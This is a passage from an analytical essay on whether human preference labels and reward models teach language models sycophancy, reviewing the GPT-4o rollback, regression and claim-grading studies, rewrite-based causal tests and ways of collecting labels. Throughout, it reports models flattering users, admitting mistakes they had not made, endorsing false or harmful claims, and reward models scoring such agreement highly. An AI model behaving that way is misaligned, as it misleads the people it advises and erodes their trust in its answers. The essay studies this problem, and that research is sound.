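OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. It did not attribute the problem to thumbs data alone or to pairwise labels. It also did not say what the primary reward signal consisted of. That signal may have included human comparisons, AI judgments or both, so the episode can't show that pairwise labels protect against flattery.

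Users' immediate reactions also didn't reveal the problem before release. OpenAI reported that people who tried the update in testing seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns taken together. It didn't publish separate results for each measure. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

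The case fits the argument for hindsight feedback, since people approved of responses that OpenAI soon considered bad for them. But OpenAI didn't publish measurements of what happened to people who followed the model's advice, so the evidence for harm is the company's own judgment of the model's behaviour. Many users may also have liked the update because the model agreed with them, regardless of how they expected its advice to turn out.

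After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Ratings collected later would help detect advice that visibly fails, such as a recommendation for a television without the promised resolution. They would help less with failures that users never discover, so the buyer of the $950 dishwasher might still give five stars a year later.

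## Do raters reward agreement with the user?

A good chatbot response agrees with a user who says cooked rice keeps for three or four days in the fridge, but disagrees with one who says it keeps for two weeks. An analyst can count a response's words or bullet points without knowing anything about rice, but has to check the user's claim to tell whether the response was right to agree.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and go along with their views. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of it. A common explanation is that raters reward sycophancy. To support that explanation, the labels would have to show that raters prefer *inappropriate* agreement, where a response endorses a user's claim that it should correct, qualify or resist. A general preference for agreement is weaker evidence, because users are often right.

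### The regression behind the claim

The claim that preference labels reward agreement comes in large part from the Anthropic paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta often gave way to users. For example, when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 98% of the time admitted to a mistake it hadn't made. The researchers then looked for a cause in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

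GPT-4 compared 15,000 sampled pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. Each feature is 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are about equal. A Bayesian logistic regression then predicts the rater's choice from all the features at once. It starts by assuming that most feature weights are close to zero and updates them using the data. It predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

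Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices. It stayed near the top when the team left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

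The regression gives truthfulness and agreement separate weights, so it doesn't show that raters prefer a false endorsement to a true correction. If the two responses were otherwise equal, raters would prefer the endorsement only if agreement had a larger weight than truthfulness. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show whether raters like agreement less when the user is wrong.

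The agreement feature is also very broad. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. A vegetarian recipe agrees with the stated preference of a user who asks for one, so some of the effect may come from raters rewarding responses that did what the user asked. The reported effect also combines explicit and implicit agreement, because the regression couldn't separate the two features reliably. Combining them is sensible, but it gives agreement an advantage when it is ranked against single features.

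### Persuasive support for a misconception

Sharma and colleagues also directly compared truthful responses with ones that agreed with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that Georgia grows the most peaches of any US state, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, and called those with the highest probabilities the hardest. For each misconception they prepared a response that agreed persuasively, a correction without an explanation, and a correction with one.

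The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction gave no details, and the agreeing response was the one an earlier Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing response, although for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for explanations.

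Five crowdworkers compared each pair of responses, one agreeing with the user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The test therefore measures whether outsiders can recognize a persuasive falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

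### Grading the claim and the response separately

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) checks whether agreement with the user was warranted. A language model first finds the claims in the user's message and labels each as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then grades how the response treats each claim, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), with neutral responses in the middle. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one.

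One of the study's examples shows why the grader assesses each claim separately. A tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months plans to create several accounts and destroy the landlord's online ratings. The anger is justified, but the plan amounts to posting fake reviews. A good response sympathizes with the anger and objects to the plan, while one that describes the reviews as "just sharing what happened" endorses both.

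The team sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept only those where the user made at least one claim. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the more agreeable response | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
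| Raters chose the less agreeable response | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Both responses were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference as weak and concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate. It is weak partly because ties are the most common result in all three datasets. But a reward model learns about agreement only from the pairs that aren't ties, so the results are worth recalculating without them.

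| When the responses differ | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more agreeable response wins | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| The only response with inappropriate agreement wins | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| The only response with inappropriate pushback wins | 41% | 26% | 39% |

By this measure, HH-RLHF and the Arena favour agreement equally. Inappropriate agreement wins more often than it loses in both datasets (second row), which is less reassuring than the study's summary. In HH-RLHF, it wins almost as often as agreement in general. The third row shows that raters clearly dislike it when a model challenges a user who is right, so some of their apparent preference for agreement is a dislike of wrongful contradiction.

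None of these figures adjust for length, tone or completeness.

### What happens when the user is wrong?

The clearest differences between the datasets appear when the team splits the pairs by the type of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
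| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF fits the view that raters mostly reward agreement when the user is right, since the gap almost disappears for invalid moral claims. The Arena doesn't fit this view, because the gap there is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid claims of either kind.

Some of these slices could be small, because the team reported any slice with more than 100 pairs. The team gave no confidence intervals, but with 100 pairs, half of them tied, the margin of error would be about ±14 points. The Arena's +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, while Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily be due to chance. The Community Alignment result is better evidence that those raters had no strong preference for misplaced agreement than that they disliked it.

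The gap also varied with the user's attitude, which the grader judged by how open each user seemed to disagreement. For unverifiable claims in the Arena, such as a complaint about a boss, the gap was +17.2 when the user seemed to want validation and +5.3 when the user seemed open to criticism. For invalid claims from open users, it was −3.5. Arena voters judge responses to their own prompts, so a voter who wants support may reject a correction that another voter would welcome.

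Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the contrast is partly due to how each project collects its labels, and that more representative raters and more diverse responses may capture preferences against misplaced agreement. Several of them helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters, because the responses differ too. Community Alignment's raters also didn't consistently resist misplaced agreement. Among those in the United States, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones.

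### How much does the automated grader matter?

The team checked the grader against three of its own members, who labelled 299 responses and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on inappropriate agreement 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common such agreement is.

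Grades also differed between language models. The main results come from Gemini 3 Flash. On pairs that Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded, any two of the three models gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for 71% to 78% of responses. Any two agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The gaps were still positive in every dataset with all three models, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in the Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

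Random grading errors make a preference look weaker than it is. If the more agreeable response actually won 65% of the time and the grader labeled the wrong response as more agreeable in a fifth of pairs, the measured win rate would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%. Systematic errors could make the preference look stronger. For example, if the grader tends to read fluent, friendly responses as more agreeable, some of the measured preference for agreement is a preference for fluency and friendliness.

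### Sympathy in personal advice

Many requests for advice contain no claim that can be checked. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called ELEPHANT for these cases. The test builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the positive self-image people try to maintain in front of others. A response can protect a user's face by offering sympathy without criticism, or by avoiding anything that feels like an order or a correction.

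The team applied the test to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, two thirds of them from PRISM. They used GPT-4o to label whether the preferred and rejected responses showed each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example | More common in preferred responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Telling someone that it's understandable to feel anxious about an unanswered text | Yes |
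| Indirect language | "Here are some strategies that might help" | Yes |
| Indirect action | Suggesting better communication when the user may need to leave a relationship | No significant difference |
| Accepting the user's framing | Giving tips on becoming fearless to someone who was nearly hit by a car | No significant difference |

The two behaviours that raters favoured mostly concern wording, while the other two concern the advice itself. This suggests that raters reward responses for sounding supportive. That isn't necessarily a fault, since telling an anxious person that their worry is understandable may be both kind and true.

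The lack of a difference for framing is weak evidence that raters don't care about it. In the team's tests of eight language models, an average of 90% of responses accepted the user's framing. If two responses each had a 90% chance of doing so independently, they would differ in only 18% of pairs, so the data would provide little evidence of what raters prefer. The result for indirect action is more informative because only 53% of the models' responses recommended only indirect action, so pairs should differ more often.

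The final version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again concludes that preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this version covers four datasets and the differences are small. Some of the labels also aren't human judgments, since the first version included 99 requests from the AI-scored UltraFeedback.

### Advice about people's own conflicts

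An outsider may judge a response differently from the person it flatters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people receiving advice about conflicts with others. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, including when users described deception or illegal behaviour.

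The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In some, participants considered a conflict the researchers described, and in another they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it.

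This experiment provides stronger evidence of harm than any of the dataset studies, because the researchers controlled which kind of advice people received and measured its effects. It is less direct evidence about preference labels, because the participants judged advice about interpersonal conflicts, while most labels concern recipes, essays and factual questions. It also measured harm to people's intentions rather than what they did, and some of them might have apologized later anyway.

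Hindsight feedback, which can reveal a bad television recommendation, might not help much here, because someone who decides not to apologize may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship. The other person in the conflict is also harmed but doesn't rate the response.

### Can all of these results be true?

The two studies differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, matching the user's views raises a response's chance of winning to at most about 56%, with other features held fixed. In Meta's study of the same dataset, which doesn't control for other features here, the more agreeable response wins 59% of untied pairs. The studies define agreement differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but both show a modest average preference for agreement.

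A modest average can also hide a strong preference on some topics. If invalid moral claims made up 3% of the Arena pairs, their gap of +23.4 would add only 0.7 points to the overall figure. So people seeking advice about a quarrel could strongly favour a flattering response, as participants in the *Science* experiments did, without changing the site's average much.

Raters who reward agreement only when the user is right could still produce a sycophantic reward model. Suppose every pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and the agreeing response wins 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish these cases has to give agreement the same score in both, and that score depends on how often users are right.

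| Share of users who are right | Agreeing response wins overall | Score advantage for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 80% | 70% | +0.85 |

When 80% of users are right, this reward model predicts that a false endorsement will beat a correction 70% of the time, although raters chose the endorsement only 30% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset with many valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward broadly. They haven't tested this, because they didn't train any models on the preference labels they examined.

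A real reward model is trained on a great deal of text and can recognize many false claims, so it should do better than the one in the table. Plausible falsehoods are the hardest for it to recognize, and Claude 2's reward model did worst on them. To test how much this matters, Sharma and colleagues told a language model to agree with misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each. Some of the responses corrected the user anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic response as the best about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truth would still have picked one about 25% of the time.

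Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when the team used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, repeated mistakes and answers biased towards the user's opinion became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human preference labels can't be the only cause.

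## How can one test whether a feature causes the choice?

In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, agreement with the user has a positive weight, but raters may have preferred the agreeing responses for something else about them. An experiment can rule this out by changing the feature directly. For example, a researcher can write a warm version and a neutral version of the good answer about cooked rice, with the same facts in the same order. If people consistently prefer the warm version, warmth must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

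### Effects on raters and on reward models

Write $y_1$ for the copy with the feature and $y_0$ for the copy without it. Researchers can use the same pair to measure two effects:

$$\text{effect on the score} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big], \qquad \text{effect on raters} = \Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) - 50\%.$$

Both are averages, so they depend on the responses researchers start from. For example, adding warmth to a curt answer may matter more than removing it from a friendly one.

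A feature can affect raters' choices and the reward model's score differently. Because of confounding, a reward model may give higher scores for warmth even though no rater cared about it, and Hou and colleagues point out that AI judges can pick up such features too. A reward model can also fail to learn that raters strongly dislike a feature if that feature hardly varied in its training pairs. Developers should therefore test the reward model to learn what training will encourage, but finding out what people like requires testing people.

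### Why one rewrite isn't enough

The usual way to make the copies is a counterfactual rewrite, in which a language model edits a response to change only one feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to do this in *RATE* and scored the rewrites with several reward models.

GPT-4o often changed more than the researchers asked. In one HH-RLHF conversation, the assistant didn't understand the phrase "task rabbit" and asked the user to clarify. When told to make this response positive and change nothing else, GPT-4o explained what the company Task Rabbit does. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but an answer should score higher than a request for clarification regardless of tone. GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked, so comparing an original with its rewrite often also measures the effect of better spelling.

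### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator, corrects for these stray changes by having the model rewrite the response a second time:

1. Take a response without the feature and have the model add it.
2. Have the model remove the feature from the result.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

If a response already has the feature, GPT-4o removes it and then adds it back. Either way, GPT-4o writes both texts in the comparison, so both should have clean spelling and tidy formatting.

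Suppose the score is the sum of $f(w)$, which depends on whether the feature is present ($w = 1$) or absent ($w = 0$), and $g(\xi)$, which depends on everything that the rewriting might disturb. Let $\xi_0$, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ describe the original, the first rewrite and the second. For an original with the feature,

$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = f(1) - f(0) + \big[g(\xi_0) - g(\xi_1)\big],$$

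$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = f(1) - f(0) + \big[g(\xi_2) - g(\xi_1)\big].$$

If GPT-4o always corrects typos, the bracket in the upper line is negative for every response with typos, and collecting more responses does not change this. The bracket in the lower line averages zero as long as GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. The table shows two of the reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words.

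| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Vowel effect from one rewrite | Vowel effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around…" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Comparing the two original reviews gives an estimated effect of −2.4 for starting with a vowel. A single rewrite of the first review gives −2.0, because GPT-4o fixed the spelling while changing "It was great" to "Great". With two rewrites, both versions have correct spelling and the effect disappears. GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the second review, but it kept the "ex" when it rewrote the text again, so that change cancelled out too. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as more typos were added, while the other two estimates moved further from zero.

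The method fails if the stray changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, for example if lengthening a response adds facts while shortening it removes caveats. It can also fail if the stray changes interact with the feature, as they would if typos lowered a reward model's score more in formal responses. Some edits also make no sense. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the result was a question about whether the user wanted the clothes to be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

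### Does length itself raise the score?

Reward models usually score longer responses higher, just as longer responses tend to win in the Arena's vote regressions. Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length when they estimated it by rewriting each response twice than when they compared long responses with short ones directly. They suggest that the length bias measured in reward models may be mainly an artefact of direct comparisons.

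The paper's appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher when one rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. One original, which starts in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", scores 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version has proper capitals and smoother prose, and scores 0.155. The shortened version of that rewrite keeps the improvements and scores 0.147. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the effect of tidier writing can be mistaken for an effect of length.

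The small effect has other possible explanations. GPT-4o was told only to make an answer longer or shorter, and its edits may have changed the length by less than the typical gap between long and short answers in the dataset. A reward model might also raise its score for added detail and lower it for padding, and the two effects could offset each other in the average.

Later evidence is mixed:

- Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied double rewriting to responses from GPT-4o and reported a 60.1% preference for the more verbose version among the models they tested. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way.
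- *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats length bias as well established and notes that language models write at greater length after RLHF. A reward for useful detail could also cause this.
- *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs that some reward models have overcorrected after training meant to remove length bias.

None of these repeats the comparison by Reber and colleagues on the same reward models. The effect of length probably varies from one reward model to another, and a raw correlation is a poor estimate of its size.

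### Designing the experiment for people

Market researchers have long used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options whose attributes vary independently. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that this lets researchers recover how much weight people give each attribute when trading one off against another. Political scientists also use the method and usually report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the combinations of the other attributes.

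A small study of preference labels could test the effects of padding, warmth and bulleted lists. The researchers collect several hundred prompts with one response each, and write eight versions of every response, one for each combination of the three features. For each pair, they toss a coin per feature to decide which of the two responses gets it. Raters might, for example, compare a warm, padded paragraph with a neutral, concise list. Any two features then appear in different responses in about half of the pairs, as expected when the features are uncorrelated.

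The study needs several safeguards, since other influences on choices can be larger than the effects it is looking for.

- **Editing.** A language model should produce every version, including the plain one. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity. Comparing an edited response with an untouched one would mix this preference with the effect of the feature.
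- **Position.** The researchers should randomize which response appears first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large conjoint survey about AI regulation, people chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time.
- **Blinding.** Raters shouldn't know where a text came from or which features the study is testing. Participants in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) selected AI-written passages 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, but 61.5% of the time when the labels credited them to a human.
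- **Repeats.** Each rater should see a few pairs twice, with the sides swapped, so that the researchers can tell wavering from differences in taste.
- **Checks on the edits.** Other people should confirm that each edit changed the intended feature and left the facts alone.

The number of pairs depends on the size of the effect. If the feature raises a response's win rate from 50% to $p$, a study with an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs about

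$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs, each with a different prompt and one rater.

| Win rate with the feature | Change | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2 points | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 5 points | about 780 |
| 60% | 10 points | about 190 |

Detecting a five-point change therefore takes about 780 pairs. The researchers can use the same pairs to test all three features, because each feature differs in every pair. Correcting for testing three features raises the number to about 1,040. If the researchers instead chose the features of each response separately, half the pairs wouldn't differ in warmth, so the researchers would need twice as many pairs.

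Unreliable raters also increase the number of pairs a study needs. If a fifth of choices are random, a five-point effect shrinks to four points, and the study needs about 1,220 pairs instead of 780. Three ratings of one pair provide less information than single ratings of three pairs, because people judging the same pair react to the same quirks in it. With a correlation of 0.2 between their choices, the study would need about 1,100 ratings on 365 pairs, instead of 780 ratings on 780 pairs.

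A study of this size is feasible, since Wu collected 1,000 choices from 50 people, but it would estimate only average effects. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants differed consistently in how much they favored longer responses, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate each person's preference well. To measure individual tastes, researchers would need far more choices from each rater.

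### Experiments on people in 2025 and 2026

Full conjoint experiments on preference labels are hard to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest by testing five features separately: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They showed people 100 double-rewritten pairs per feature and took the majority of three judgments on each pair. They then gave the same pairs to four reward models and three language models acting as judges, so the effects on people and models can be compared directly.

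Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The gap was smallest for lists, where people and reward models chose the list version about equally often and disagreed on about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time and chose the jargon-filled or vague version much more often than people did.

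People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but people and models disagreed on 40.6% of these pairs. They would have disagreed on 50% if both had chosen by coin toss. The language-model judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. The study's example of flattery praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise, so the result has little bearing on whether people prefer false agreement to a correction.

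The study also shows that experimental results can differ from correlations in ordinary labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. When the team isolated jargon by rewriting responses, people favoured it less. Jargon may therefore have won in the training data partly because of other features that came with it. Lists, however, had a stronger relationship with people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference. The instructions also asked participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have added to this effect.

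With 100 pairs per feature, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 14 points or more. It is good evidence that models and people differ on jargon and vagueness, but it can't measure the modest effects that most regressions find.

Other experiments have randomly varied how a chatbot talks without collecting choices between responses. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), 168 people rated their experience with a chatbot that gave feedback in different styles. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) independently varied a companion chatbot's avatar and whether it adapted its language to the user, then measured how its 162 participants related to it. The *Science* experiments on sycophantic advice are also of this kind. These studies show that such experiments are practical, but their outcomes can't be converted into win rates in preference labels.

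### Features inside the reward model

Researchers can also look for causes inside a reward model. The autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used describes how two texts differ. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* puts one inside the reward model itself, in a design called SARM. SARM keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers and converts their output for the last token into sparse features. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter model, this comes to 65,536 features with at most 192 active at a time. The score is a weighted sum,

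$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight.

Every score can therefore be broken down exactly into contributions from features. GPT-4o names each feature after reading texts that activate it. One called "derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight, and one called "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since this version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) select the autoencoder directions related to preference and train a small scoring layer on them, with less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters.

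The SARM team also found the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else.

Part of this result is guaranteed. Multiplying a weight by $c$ changes a score by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, so the scores must move wherever the feature is active. The experiment adds evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe responses to safety prompts. It doesn't show that the feature represents safety, because a feature for polite refusals could produce the same result. The names GPT-4o gives to features are also not always reliable. For example, one of the three texts listed under "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask more questions. A stronger test would be to rewrite a response to make it less safe but equally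 polite, then check whether both the feature's activation and the score fall.

Finding that a feature is active when scores are high is weaker evidence still, since it is only another correlation. In experiments on ordinary language models, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found some features that were active when a model described itself as an AI. Researchers would normally name such features after that behavior, but turning them up made one model switch to a contemplative voice and another start writing as "we", so the name would not have described their effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes the reverse problem, that looking only at when features are active can miss some that affect the output.

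Interventions on features can also mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that a model may spread the same information over several features, so removing one understates its role. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of small test models, the first version of the code pushed one feature in the wrong direction and measured exactly zero effect for a genuine match. Changing a feature can also have side effects, as a rewrite can. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites work in which steering made a model safer but worse at unrelated tasks.

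Correlations can still be good enough for choosing which features to test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) selected features with and without a measure of their causal effect and found, to its authors' surprise, that leaving out this measure hardly affected how well the features steered the model.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) both searches for features and tests whether they affect the score. A language model proposes explanations for a reward model's scores, and the method keeps only those that pass counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the team found six ways a response might get a high score without being better. Testing whether human raters share these weaknesses would require showing them the edited pairs.

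## How can labels be collected and used so that features come apart?

Rewriting responses can show that raters like warmth, but a reward model still learns from ordinary labels, where the warm responses may also be the accurate ones. Developers can separate features like these when they choose the responses, question raters, or train the reward model.

### Choosing responses that differ in the right way

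The cheapest way to separate correlated features is often to choose which pairs of responses to label, because a language model can write many responses for less than the price of one human label. Suppose accuracy and length correlate at 0.9, so that the more accurate response is shorter in only 144 of 1,000 pairs. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 possible pairs, and on average about four of them will have a more accurate response that is shorter. The developer can send one of those pairs to the rater and drop the rest. Selecting pairs by their features doesn't bias the estimated weights, as long as the developer selects before seeing any labels and the regression includes every feature that matters.

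A program can count words, but someone has to check the responses for accuracy before the developer can use it to select pairs. When two features correlate this strongly, the responses in pairs where they conflict tend to differ only slightly on both, so raters will find them hard to judge. The developer can ask a model to write pairs with larger differences, such as a short correct answer and a long incorrect one.

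Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, applied this approach to people's values when they built the Community Alignment dataset. They first had about 15,000 people in five countries choose between responses to everyday prompts. The responses varied along two dimensions from a worldwide survey of values: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus survival (personal autonomy versus economic and physical security). People's choices covered the whole range. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably broaden the range of values in their responses.

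Independently sampled responses therefore give raters little choice on these dimensions. The team instead asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one response of each underrepresented kind, averaged across models.

| Value expressed | Four independent samples | Four responses written together |
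|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The team then tested whether a model could learn a preference for each value from such data. They used the prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: independent samples from one model, the dataset's original responses from 21 models, and responses that one model wrote together. For each value, GPT-4o chose the response that better expressed it. Llama models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat their untuned versions only about half the time. Those fine-tuned on the jointly written responses won around 70–90% of the time.

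GPT-4o both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that varied responses make a simulated rater's known preference learnable. The released dataset does include 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. In each conversation, raters first chose among four responses, three written jointly and one ordinary response from Llama.

The request for diverse values lets every other feature vary too, including relevance. The losing responses about sustainability probably lost because they were less relevant. A stricter request would keep the facts, length and format the same in every response and vary only the values. But all such requests make the pairs less like the responses the reward model will later score.

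### Separate ratings

When raters only pick the better of two responses, they decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy, length and tone. For Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, people instead gave each response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With these scores for the two answers about cooked rice, a developer can see that one is both more correct and longer, and can decide how much correctness and length should count.

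The human ratings in *HelpSteer2* separate some qualities much better than others. Verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness, so including both in a regression barely reduces the precision of the estimates. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, which multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 8.6 when a regression includes both.

The high correlation may partly come from the rating form itself. A rater who likes a response overall may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar when crowdworkers marked off-topic responses as less factual. Suppose two qualities really correlate at 0.3, and a general impression that varies as much as either quality is added to both ratings. The ratings will then correlate at

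$$\frac{0.3 + 1}{1 + 1} = 0.65.$$

Having a different person rate each quality would keep one person's impression from affecting more than one score, but it costs more because every rater has to read the responses. Raters who are asked about accuracy separately may still lack the time or knowledge to check it. Hindsight feedback is one way to address this.

### Training on written reasons

Raters can also say why they chose a response. Community Alignment includes a written reason for 44% of its comparisons. In one, a rater praised a response for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method for training on such reasons.

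One example is a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can predict all the choices from colour. A model that does this will favour a small red box over a large blue one. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" to the label identifies size as the feature that mattered.

ReCouPLe turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$ with a language model that stays fixed during training. A second network represents the robot's behaviour as a list $\phi$ of the same length. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

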